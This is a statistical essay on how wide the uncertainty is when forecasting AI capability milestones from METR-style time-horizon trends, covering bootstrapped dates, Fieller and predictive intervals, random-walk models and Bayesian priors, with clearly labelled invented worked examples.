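A forecaster who has bootstrapped the trend can calculate a crossing date from each draw and take percentiles of those dates. This doesn't require a formula for the uncertainty of a ratio. Each draw's slope and height come from the same refitted line, so the dates account for the correlation between them.

The resulting interval has about the right lopsided shape, but it is too narrow for the same reasons that a percentile interval for the slope is.

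| Nominal 95% interval, ten-model example (invented) | Months after last release |
|---|---|
| Slope interval alone, from a fixed end point | 14.6 to 22.0 |
| Bootstrapped dates, unscaled residuals | 12.5 to 24.3 |
| Bootstrapped dates, rescaled residuals | 12.0 to 25.3 |
| Delta method | 9.9 to 25.1 |
| Fieller | 11.2 to 27.0 |

Hwang's (1995) bootstrap method avoids both the narrowness and the problem with infinite limits. It bootstraps Fieller's test statistic instead of the date, uses the resulting percentiles in place of ±t*, and solves the same quadratic. In Franz's simulations it performed as well as Fieller's method with large enough samples, and in theory it does better with skewed data. With fewer than 15 observations its coverage was slightly too low, so it has little advantage for a ten-model trend.

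Draws with flat or falling trends never reach the threshold, so their crossing date is "never", which belongs after every finite date when the forecaster sorts the results. Software does not do this by default. A falling line gives a negative number of months, which is sorted among the earliest dates, and a flat line causes a division by zero, which a program may drop as an error.

If the growth rate in the example had a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.022, about 16% of the draws would have zero or negative growth. This calculation keeps the end point fixed to simplify the arithmetic.

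| Treatment of flat and falling draws (invented) | Median, months | 80% interval, months |
|---|---|---|
| Count as "never" | 17.5 | 7.7 to never |
| Drop | 14.6 | 7.4 to 58 |
| Keep as negative numbers of months | 12.4 | −31 to 50 |

Dropping the draws that never cross turns an interval with no upper end into one less than five years wide. It also makes the median three months earlier, because it removes only slow outcomes. An 80% interval ends at the 90th percentile, so it has no upper end once more than 10% of the draws fail to cross. For a 95% interval, the threshold is 2.5%.

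### METR's sensitivity analysis of the one-month date

Kwa and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the date when AI systems reach a 167-hour horizon. For each source of error, they perturbed the data 10,000 times, refitted and extended the line each time, and drew the resulting dates as a box plot in its own row. The boxes run from the 25th to the 75th percentile and the whiskers from the 10th to the 90th, so the whiskers span an 80% interval.

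Three rows resample the tasks, the runs and the models. The row for models has the small-sample narrowness described earlier, because there were only 12 models. A row for analysis choices uses ten combinations of settings, which vary the strength of the penalty on steep success curves and whether large task families are given less weight. Kwa and colleagues report that the trend is not sensitive to these choices. Another row multiplies each task's length by a random factor that reflects how much human completion times vary. A coauthor later wrote in METR's January 2026 note that this noise had minimal impact on the results.

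The central estimate is mid-2029, and the 80% interval is about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues say the interval is narrow because their analysis gives a low probability to doubling times much longer than eight months. About eight doublings remain, counting from OpenAI's o1, so a doubling time of eight months instead of seven delays the crossing by only eight months.

The paper gives two upper ends for the interval, mid-2030 and mid-2031. Mid-2030 fits this width better, although mid-2031 would make the interval lopsided, as intervals for a ratio usually are. The January note gives the date from a linear extrapolation simply as 2030.

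Later measurements have been closer to the row for the 2024–2025 trend than to the main forecast. That row puts half of the probability in 2027 or earlier. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November 2026, which is 2.6 doublings short of 167 hours. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend would reach 167 hours in about September 2027. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, it would get there by about mid-2028, the early end of the original 80% interval. The comparison is rough because 27 hours is the top of a range measured on different tasks rather than a point on the fitted line.

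### Fewer tasks and fewer years

The two-year width depended heavily on METR's very short tasks. Soon after the paper came out, a critic reran the analysis with only the 32 tasks that had never been public in any form, in case models had seen the others in training. The extrapolated date moved to mid-2039, or to mid-2032 if the trend started with GPT-4o.

Thomas Kwa replied that the restriction had removed most of the statistical power. He estimated that going from 170 tasks to 32 makes the error bars √(170/32), or 2.3, times as wide. The private tasks are also too hard for any model before GPT-4, so those models have no measurable horizon and the trend covers two years instead of six. By his estimate, this makes the error bars on the slope another three times as wide, for a combined factor of 6.9.

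The factor of three is right for the slope's standard error if the models keep the same relative spacing. The calculation does not account for the loss of the early models, which would widen the error bars further. On the other hand, the factor of 2.3 applies only to error from the choice of tasks, because scatter between models doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The figure of 6.9 is therefore a rough estimate.

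Kwa also reran the forecast. Restoring the very short tasks gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, close to the original result. Restoring both those tasks and a set of eight-hour research tasks gave a forecast date for a one-month horizon similar to the paper's, but with much wider error bars. When he restored neither set, the program stopped because some draws had negative slopes. Kwa suppressed the errors and used the trend from 2024 and 2025, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to mid-2047. He described this as consistent with the main result but uninformative.

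Even that interval may be too short. If suppressing the errors meant dropping the draws with negative slopes, the correct upper end is later than 2047. If those draws made up more than a tenth of the total, the interval has no upper end.

The critic accepted the point about the short tasks and corrected the analysis. When the short tasks were kept and the non-private longer tasks were still left out, the date moved back by only half a year for the full trend and by two years for the trend since GPT-4o. Most of the delay to 2039 had therefore come from losing the early models. Another METR researcher described a similar problem in a very early version of the project, which used only models released within six months of each other. Extending that trend by one year gave a 95% interval of 30 minutes to two years for the time horizon.

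### Slope errors and level errors

Kwa and colleagues argue that errors in the growth rate matter much more than errors in the horizons. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they estimate that AI will reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. A doubling time twice as long would delay that date by another 4.8 years, while a starting horizon half as long would delay it by only 0.6 years.

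If N doublings remain and each takes T months, the crossing is N × T months away. Doubling T adds N × T months, while halving the current horizon adds one more doubling, or T months. The first delay is N times the second, and here N is eight.

But the comparison uses a factor of two for both the doubling time and the horizon, and errors that large are not equally likely in the two. The paper's 95% interval for the doubling time extends roughly 19% on each side, which moves the date by 19% of 4.8 years, or 0.9 years. The intervals for single horizons extended about a factor of two in each direction, which moves it by 0.6 years. The systematic error of a factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered would move it by about 0.7 years. Plausible errors of the two kinds therefore have similar effects on the date. Fitting a line averages out the part of the horizon error that differs between models,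 but not the part they share.

A change in the threshold acts like a level error. Raising it from 167 hours to 730, a calendar month, adds 2.1 doublings, which delays the crossing date by 15 months at seven months per doubling. The critic of the private tasks had first used 730 hours and thought the difference hardly mattered on a logarithmic scale.

An error in the horizons can also change the slope if it affects some models more than others. Whether that matters depends on how much precision the forecast needs. In the January note, METR's author writes that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, since the slope is "pretty similar". In the ten-model example, lowering the first model's horizon by the same factor of six would raise the growth rate from 0.250 to 0.285 and bring the crossing forward from 17.5 months to about 14.

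Errors in the human times for long tasks are a greater concern for recent trends than for long-run ones. The note argues that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length should not change the doubling time much. That range is about 13 doublings, so an error that builds up to a factor of two across it changes the growth rate by about 8%. METR's Tom Cunningham objected that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error there could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. GPT-4o's horizon of 9 minutes and o3's of 110 minutes are only 3.6 doublings apart. If the times for long tasks were too high by a factor of two and those for short tasks were right, more than a quarter of that progress could be an artifact.

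Level errors also matter more as the threshold gets closer, because N falls. Someone could extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.6 alone, using the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra gives and a four-month doubling time. Even if the growth rate were known exactly, they would put the 167-hour crossing anywhere from 5 to 20 months after the model's release.

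## Uncertainty about the fitted line and uncertainty about the future

In the invented ten-model example, Fieller's interval of 11.2 to 27.0 months is a range for the date when the fitted line reaches 167 hours. Most readers of a forecast want to know something else, such as when a developer will release a model that can do a month of work. Forecasters often use a single date range to answer four different questions:

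1. When does the fitted line cross the threshold?
2. When would a typical new model be above the threshold, given that models scatter around the line?
3. When does the first model cross the threshold?
4. When does any of these happen if the growth rate changes after the data end?

### Adding the scatter of a new model

A new model can miss the forecast because the fitted line is wrong or because the model is above or below the true line. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

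variance of forecast error = s² × (1 + 1/n + d²/Sxx)

d is the number of months from the average release date to the new model's release. The 1 in the brackets stands for the new model's scatter around the line, 1/n for the error in the line's height, and d²/Sxx for the error in its slope. For a model released 17.5 months after the last one in the example, the three terms are 1, 0.10 and 0.96, so the scatter accounts for about half of the variance.

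Including this variance in Fieller's calculation widens the range from 11.2–27.0 months to 8.1–30.0 months. The wider range is a predictive interval, so a model released 8.1 months after the last one would have about a 2.5% chance of exceeding 167 hours, and one released 30.0 months after the last one would have about a 97.5% chance.

More data about past models would narrow this range only up to a point. Even a forecaster who knew the true line and scatter exactly would give a range of 11.3 to 23.8 months for a single new model.

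The calculation also assumes that new models scatter as much as old ones, which is doubtful near the top of a test suite. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings from measurement error alone. The example allows only 0.8 doublings for all sources of scatter together.

### The first model to cross

The first model above the threshold is the earliest success in a series of attempts. If the line is known exactly, the chance that model i exceeds the threshold is

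pᵢ = Φ((line at release i − log threshold) / s)

where Φ is the standard normal probability used earlier. If the models' residuals are independent, the chance that none of the first k models has crossed is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k). The result depends on how often developers release models, which does not affect the date when the line crosses.

| Time between releases (invented example, line known exactly) | Average date of first crossing, months after last release | Chance of a crossing by month 16 |
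|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 19.0 | 35% |
| 2 months | 17.3 | 44% |
| 1 month | 15.8 | 60% |
| Half a month | 14.5 | 81% |

The fitted line crosses the threshold at 17.5 months. If a model is released only every four months, the first one above the threshold arrives a little later than that on average, because a model can't cross until it is released. With more than about six releases a year, the first crossing tends to come before 17.5 months. Three or four developers that each release a few strong models a year would together exceed that rate.

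This head start is smaller if the models share a developer or a training method, because their deviations from the line are then correlated and ten releases give fewer than ten independent chances of landing far above it. It is also smaller if the forecaster fitted the line only to record-setting models, because the line then already follows the best of several releases and new models are less likely to be far above it.

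Measurement error makes the first *measured* crossing come too early. When testers measure many models near the threshold, the first score above 167 hours is likely to be an overestimate. The first model whose true horizon is above 167 hours may appear some months later.

### If the growth rate changes

All the ranges so far assume that the growth rate stays the same after the last release. Suppose instead that the future rate differs from the past one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 doublings a month. For simplicity, the calculation starts from a fixed horizon of 8 hours and leaves out the scatter of new models.

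The past growth rate has a standard error of 0.022. Combining it with the possible change gives √(0.022² + 0.05²) = 0.055, so a 95% range for the future growth rate is about 0.143 to 0.357 doublings a month. Dividing the remaining 4.38 doublings by these rates gives about 12 to 31 months. The slope interval alone, from the same fixed end point, gave 14.6 to 22.0 months.

The value 0.05 is an assumption that cannot be estimated from the ten points, because all ten models came out before any later change. It strongly affects the late end of the range. A standard deviation of 0.025 gives a range of about 14 to 24 months, while 0.10 gives about 10 to 89 months.

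| What the range allows for (invented example) | 95% range, months after last release |
|---|---|
| Error in the fitted line | 11.2 to 27.0 |
| Error in the line and one new model's scatter | 8.1 to 30.0 |
| Error in the slope and a change in growth rate, from a fixed end point | about 12 to 31 |
| Error in the line, scatter and a change in growth rate | about 8 to 38 |

In the last row, the possible change in growth rate barely affects the early end of the interval, because a new rate would have had only a few months to make a difference by then. It makes the late end about eight months later.

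Past changes in the growth rate give some idea of whether 0.05 is reasonable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or 0.145, 0.165 and 0.225 doublings a month. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 0.278 doublings a month. The estimates for single years rest on few models, and the last estimate comes from a different set of tasks. Even so, the rate seems to have risen by more than 0.05 within about two years, so 0.05 looks low.

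A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 also gives almost no probability to a doubling of the growth rate, which would be five standard deviations away. Yet METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. The comparison uses a general capability index, so it doesn't translate directly into time horizons. If the growth rate in the ten-model example doubled right after the last release, the line would cross after 8.8 months, which is earlier than the lower end of Fieller's interval.

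Some forecasters moved their dates by a year or more because of that estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

### A fixed line or a random walk

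So far the example has treated the trend as a fixed line with independent scatter. Under this description, a model that does surprisingly well says almost nothing about the next one, which should again be close to the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each model starts from where the last one finished:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average gain per step, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent because every later value builds on it.

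Technology forecasters have tested this description on long records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied it to the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m changes, the variance of the error τ steps ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made, and the second from error in the estimated drift. The fixed line's variance, s² × (1 + 1/n + d²/Sxx), also contains a squared term, because the effect of an error in the slope or drift grows with distance. With unlimited past data, the fixed line's variance would fall to s² at any forecast distance, while the random walk's variance would still be K²τ, which keeps growing as the forecast extends further ahead.

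To compare the two in the ten-model example, we have to choose K to fit the same data. A ten-step random walk has, on average, a residual scatter of about 0.89K around a line fitted to it. A random walk with K = 0.89 doublings per four-month step would therefore produce, on average, about the measured scatter of 0.8 doublings.

| Months after last release (invented example) | Standard deviation of forecast error, fixed line | Standard deviation of forecast error, random walk |
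|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 doublings | 0.94 doublings |
| 12 | 1.07 | 1.79 |
| 24 | 1.25 | 2.83 |
| 36 | 1.46 | 3.79 |

The fixed line and the random walk give nearly the same uncertainty for the next model, but after three years the random walk's is more than twice as large. The difference is even greater for dates. If the last model lies on the fitted line, the 95% predictive range for when a new model passes 167 hours is about 6 to 92 months under the random walk, compared with 8.1 to 30.0 months under the fixed line.

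Ten points are too few to show which description is right. Farmer and Lafond write that most of their own series, often 15 or 20 points long, are too short for the standard tests. They also fitted a more general model with one extra parameter, θ, which lets successive changes be correlated:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

When θ is zero, the model is the plain random walk, and when θ is −1, it is a fixed line with scatter. Values in between describe a random walk with measurement error. Estimates of θ for single technologies varied widely. The chemicals phenol and acrylonitrile each had 14 years of data and the same average fall in cost, but their estimates were −1 and +1 respectively, the two extremes.

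Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled the technologies. For each possible past date, they estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it and compared the forecast with what followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The random walk was more accurate on average than a regression line, especially at short range, and its formula predicted the size of the errors well. Successive changes tended to be positively correlated, which makes errors grow faster than in a plain random walk.

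The test is limited as evidence about AI because its data measure costs rather than capabilities. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over the whole record, a selection that a forecaster in the past could not have made.

They also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and fitted two curves to the relationship. At the growth rate in the ten-model example, one curve gives K of about 0.7 doublings per four-month step and the other gives about 1.3, compared with the 0.89 used above. Both values are long extrapolations, because the cost of the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while the time horizon in the example grows by a factor of eight a year.

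A steady past trend can still leave much uncertainty about the future. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, yet Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

AI progress probably contains both permanent and temporary shocks. A better training method has a lasting effect because later models use it too, while an error in measuring one model doesn't carry over to the next. How a forecaster should respond to a surprising result depends on the mix of the two. For example, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A forecaster who treats that surprise as permanent and adds ten months of growth at the old doubling time of seven months would predict about 32 hours by the end of the year, whereas the long-run trend implied less than 20.

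Cotra's revised forecast, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was much higher, at more than 100 hours if anyone could measure it. This was partly because AI agents had already completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on harder tasks, which is closer to the 32 hours than to Cotra's figure.

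### What published date ranges include

Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies that found that forecast intervals based on a fit's own residuals are usually too narrow. Many published forecasts of AI capabilities report such an interval or a narrower one, and some report no interval for the date.

Kwa and colleagues give a two-year-wide 80% range for when the fitted line reaches a one-month horizon. None of their perturbations adds a future model's scatter around the line or a schedule of model releases. The range also leaves out trend changes and doubts about real-world tasks, which they say make up most of their uncertainty.

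The paper discusses what could change the trend but doesn't put numbers on these possibilities. Training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would be more likely to speed up the trend. Slower growth in computing power could hold it back, though better algorithms might partly make up for that. If the omitted sources of uncertainty account for more than half of the total variance, a complete 80% range would be at least √2 times as wide, or at least about 2.8 years instead of two.

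The paper's discussion section presents the interval for the fitted line as an "80% confidence interval for the release date of AI" that can complete month-long software tasks. The same sentence makes this conditional on the trend continuing and carrying over to real-world tasks, so it mentions both omissions. But the release date is when the first model reaches that level, which depends on how far individual models scatter around the line and how often developers release them. A reader who remembers only the dates will probably take them as a forecast of that event.

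Uncertainty about how benchmark results carry over to real work can matter as much as any uncertainty in the trend fit. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the same gap applied to the ten-model example and stayed constant, a one-month horizon on real work would come about 20 months after the benchmark trend line reached one month, or 38 months after the last release. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

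In the "Rosetta Stone" paper of December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.55 units a year, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They then extended the trend three years, to a score of around 4.4 in October 2028, and converted that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They don't explain how they calculated the second interval, and its upper end is lower than the uncertainty in the slope alone would suggest. By their own conversion formula, three years of growth at 0.45 units a year would give about 6 weeks, and at 0.67 about 64 weeks. Scatter, error in the conversion and a possible change in the trend would add further uncertainty.

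Their data also suggest that the trend has already changed once. When they allowed a single break, the best fit put it in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. Both rates are outside the interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval describes the average slope over the whole period, so it can be accurate and still exclude the current rate. Three years at 0.689 instead of 0.55 would make the forecast time horizon nearly five times as long.

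The break itself is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' method detected accelerations in an average of 38% of simulated data sets that had none, and the measured speed-up of 1.95 times was just below their threshold of two. When they extended the trend from September 2024, the forecast was slightly too low over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models were just arriving.

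*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends a trend line much further and reports much less about its uncertainty. It fits ordinary least squares to METR's 80% time horizons for ten models and projects the line to the end of 2030, when AI's time horizon would be roughly 5,000 times GPT-4's and 200 times GPT-5's. The models were selected by searching for "gpt" in their names, so all ten come from OpenAI, five are versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 are missing.

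They report no interval for this projection. Elsewhere in the paper they give a doubling time of 6.8 months with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months, but that interval describes the slope of a separate fit to all 32 models in METR's data. Applying it to the five years between the last model and the end of 2030 would turn the factor of 5,000 into a range of about 2,200 to 11,500. Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for 50% horizons, which over the same five years would give a result more than 200 times higher than the projection.

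## Priors on the growth rate and how much they decide

Any allowance for a future change in the growth rate, such as the 0.05 doublings a month used above, comes from the forecaster, not the data. In Bayesian regression, the forecaster states such assumptions as a prior and combines it with the measured horizons to get a posterior distribution, which yields a range of dates. With ten models, the prior can matter as much as the measurements. In the invented ten-model example, a forecaster who initially expected a doubling time of seven months could report 4.7 months instead of 4.0, and a crossing date half a year later.

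### From a prior to a range of dates

A straight-line trend has three unknowns: the level a (the height of the line at the average release date), the growth rate b and the scatter σ. The forecaster gives each one a prior. The likelihood then states how probable the measured horizons would be for any given values of the three. With independent, normal errors, each log horizon follows

yᵢ ~ Normal(a + b(xᵢ − x̄), σ²)

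By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

The standard flat prior treats all values of a and b alike and gives σ² a density proportional to 1/σ². The textbook chapter *Introduction to Bayesian Regression* shows that the posterior for the growth rate is then a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, centered on the least-squares slope and scaled by its standard error. The 95% credible interval is therefore the same as the classical interval, 0.199 to 0.301 in the example, and only the interpretation differs. If a Bayesian interval for the same line and data is narrower than the t interval, the extra precision came from the prior.

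To get dates, the forecaster draws lines from the posterior. With the flat prior, the steps are:

1. Draw 1/σ² from a gamma distribution with shape (n − 2)/2 and rate Σeᵢ²/2, which are 4 and 2.56 in the example.
2. Draw a growth rate from a normal distribution centered on the least-squares slope, with standard deviation σ/√Sxx, and a level centered on ȳ, with standard deviation σ/√n.
3. Calculate when that line reaches 167 hours, counting flat and falling lines as "never".
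4. Repeat thousands of times and sort the dates.

The resulting 95% range is 11.2 to 27.0 months after the last release, which is Fieller's interval again.

### Weighing the prior against the data

Suppose the prior for the growth rate is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ. Write b̂ for the least-squares slope and se for its standard error, and treat se as exactly known. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

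−(b − m)² / (2τ²) − (b − b̂)² / (2se²)

The sum of two quadratics is another quadratic, so the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives

posterior mean = w × m + (1 − w) × b̂, where w = (1/τ²) / (1/τ² + 1/se²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/se²)

Precision is the reciprocal of variance. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the estimate from the data, weighted by their precisions, and the posterior precision is the sum of those two precisions.

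In the example, a prior centered on a seven-month doubling time (0.143 doublings a month) with a standard deviation of 0.03 puts 95% of the probability on doubling times between 5.0 and 11.9 months. Its precision is 1,111, compared with 2,063 for the ten models, so the prior gets 35% of the weight. The estimated growth rate falls from 0.250 to 0.212 doublings a month, a doubling time of 4.7 months. The line still passes through the average point, so the lower growth rate moves the crossing date from 17.5 to 23.8 months after the last release. The new 95% range is 17.5 to 32.4 months.

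With the standard error of 0.037, which allows for correlation between neighboring data points, the same prior gets 60% of the weight. The estimated doubling time is then 5.4 months, and the crossing comes after about 30 months.

The next table keeps the prior's center at seven months and the standard error at 0.022, and varies only how sure the forecaster is.

| Standard deviation of prior (invented example) | Weight of prior | Doubling time, months | 95% interval, months | Crossing, months after last release |
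|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 71% | 5.8 | 5.1 to 6.6 | 33.1 |
| 0.03 | 35% | 4.7 | 4.0 to 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 4.3 | 3.7 to 5.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 4.1 | 3.5 to 4.9 | 18.3 |
| Flat | 0% | 4.0 | 3.4 to 4.8 | 17.5 |

The last interval is slightly narrower than the t interval of 3.3 to 5.0 months because the normal approximation treats the scatter as known.

### How many models a prior is worth

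A prior's weight is easier to judge when expressed as a number of observations. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, start from a very vague prior and ask how many observations would make it as informative as the prior being assessed. For a data set of ten observations, they consider a prior worth one observation reasonable, while a prior worth 20 would dominate the result.

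Each model in a trend fit increases the precision of the slope by, on average, the variance of the release dates divided by σ². In the example this is 132 ÷ 0.64, or 206, so the prior with a standard deviation of 0.03 adds as much precision as 1,111 ÷ 206 = 5.4 models. If the ten models had come out every two months instead of every four, each would add a quarter as much, so the same prior would match 21.5 models and get 68% of the weight.

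Stating how many data points the whole prior is worth, as a single number, can be misleading. Morita and colleagues give the example of a trial of two cancer drugs in combination. The overall prior was worth only 1.5 patients, but its parts describing each drug alone were worth 547 and 757. Such strong priors on the separate drugs were appropriate because doctors had long experience with them. In a trend fit, the overall number could hide a similar imbalance, with vague priors on the level and scatter and a very strong one on the growth rate, so forecasters should report the number for the growth rate separately.

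MD Anderson's *ESS_RegressionCalculator.R* (2009) does the calculation for linear regression. Other definitions exist, and *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) finds that only one of those it compares is predictively consistent, meaning that the prior's effective sample size plus the number of new observations equals the posterior's expected effective sample size. For a normal prior on a slope with known scatter, the precisions add, so the calculation above has this property too.

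### Flat on which scale?

A forecaster who doesn't want the prior to influence the result might treat all doubling times between 2 and 12 months as equally likely. This puts 20% of the probability on doubling times shorter than four months. The same range corresponds to growth rates between 0.083 and 0.5 doublings a month, and treating all of those rates as equally likely puts 60% of the probability on doubling times shorter than four months.

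The two priors differ because the same change in doubling time changes the growth rate more when doubling times are short. Going from 2 to 3 months lowers the growth rate by 0.167 doublings per month, while going from 11 to 12 months lowers it by less than 0.008. A flat prior on doubling time therefore implies a prior on the growth rate b proportional to 1/b², which favors slow growth.

The effect depends on how many models the forecaster has data on. The figures below are based on the assumptions that the scatter is known to be 0.8 doublings and, as before, that the four newest models have the same fitted line as all ten.

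| Prior is flat in (invented example) | Median of prior, months | Prior chance of doubling in under 4 months | With the newest four models | With all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7.0 | 20% | 24% | 43% |
| Logarithm of either quantity | 4.9 | 39% | 37% | 46% |
| Growth rate | 3.4 | 60% | 51% | 50% |

With four models, the choice of scale for the prior changes the estimated chance of fast growth by a factor of two, even though each forecaster could describe their prior as uninformative. The difference is modest with ten models.

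A log-uniform prior, which is flat on log growth rate, has the advantage of also being flat on log doubling time. A log-normal prior on the growth rate likewise gives a log-normal prior on the doubling time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which simulates how AI research might accelerate, uses log-uniform distributions for some of its inputs and a log-normal one for the growth of time horizons. Both distributions rule out zero or negative growth, which is a substantive assumption.

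### Scatter and curvature

The weights so far assume that the scatter, σ, is exactly 0.8 doublings. With ten models, the 95% interval for σ is about 0.54 to 1.53. The prior with a standard deviation of 0.03 gets 20% of the weight if σ is at the low end of that interval and 66% if it is at the high end. A forecaster's belief about scatter can therefore change the growth estimate even if their belief about growth stays the same. With only four models, the interval for σ is about 0.4 to 5 doublings, so the weight on the data depends largely on the prior for scatter.

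The same problem arises in medicine. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies in perianal fistulizing Crohn's disease* calculates that one prior for a drug's effect would carry as much information as data from 5 patients if σ in a new trial were 3.5, but as much as data from 22 patients if σ were 8.

Averaging over the uncertainty in σ, with the standard flat prior on it, increases the influence of the seven-month prior in the example. The median doubling time rises from 4.7 to about 5.0 months, and the 95% interval widens to about 4.1 to 7.0 months. The normal approximation therefore gives the data too much weight here.

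Curvature is even harder to estimate. If the forecaster lets the growth rate change steadily, by adding a squared term to the line, the change in growth rate between the first and last release has a standard error of 0.157 doublings a month, seven times that of the average growth rate. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 gets 16% of the weight when it applies to the average growth rate, but 91% when it applies to the change. Curvature has a large effect on the projected date, because one standard error of it moves the projected horizon at 17.5 months by about 2.5 doublings, when only 4.4 remain.

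Opinions about curvature therefore strongly affect published dates. In its January 2026 note, METR writes that the AI Futures timelines model is highly sensitive to how far growth departs from an exponential, and that there is little data on this departure. The forecaster ryan_greenblatt expected in August 2025 that such a departure would eventually matter a lot, but probably not before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. One reason was that a plain exponential still fitted well after many doublings. Another was a judgment that people's general skills start to matter in tasks that take a few months, rather than a day or a week.

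*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, includes a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior.

### Where priors come from

*Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation* lists meta-analyses, earlier studies, pilot studies and experts as sources of priors. A forecaster of AI progress can base a prior on an earlier series of capability measurements, growth in computing power or expert judgment.

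An earlier series has a measured growth rate, but its published interval is usually too narrow to serve as a prior. Kwa and colleagues' interval of 166 to 240 days for METR's doubling time corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.014 doublings a month, which gives the prior 71% of the weight (top row of the table). That interval covers only the error in one past average, not the difference between that average and the growth rate of another set of models in another period. The 2025 data can't determine the standard deviation of that difference. If it were 0.0265, the total would be 0.03, because the squares add. If it were 0.05, the total would be about 0.052 and the prior's weight would fall to 15%.

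A prior based on computing power needs a rule for converting compute into capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws on work that treats horizon growth as proportional to the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 in natural logarithms. Better algorithms add 1.27, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61, so the total is between about 2.2 and 5.1. Even if the conversion rule were known exactly, the top of the resulting range of growth rates would be 2.4 times the bottom.

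Forecasters use judgment for what the other two leave out. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate coding and AI research, writes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that only some of its model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The group argues that forecasters make such guesses anyway, and that writing them down in a quantitative model lets others inspect and change them. Its forecasts for full coding automation are three to five years later than in its previous model, mainly because it changed how it modeled automated research. The group says these changes affected its views more than new evidence did.

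### Counting the same models twice

The precision formula assumes that the prior and the data are separate evidence. If a forecaster estimates the prior from the same ten models that supply the data, the estimate stays at 0.25 but the standard deviation falls from 0.022 to 0.016. The interval is 29% narrower without any new information, and its real coverage is about 83% instead of 95%.

Partial overlap between the prior and the data is more common and harder to notice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists two METR doubling times: 196 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 162 to 223, and 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161. The paper uses the second as its baseline and does not combine them. A forecaster who took the long-run figure as a prior and the recent one as data would count the models released between 2023 and 2025 twice. On a logarithmic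 scale, the formula would give 168 days with an interval of 148 to 191, which is narrower than either original interval. The new interval also excludes both original estimates, which suggests that the growth rate changed and that averaging the two periods makes little sense.

Double counting can also enter through judgment. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, shortened their median estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They cited METR's faster revised trend, new models that had stayed on the fast trend, and their own further analysis of the existing data. The update separately lists the addition of data from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because he found Claude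 Opus 4.6 so impressive.

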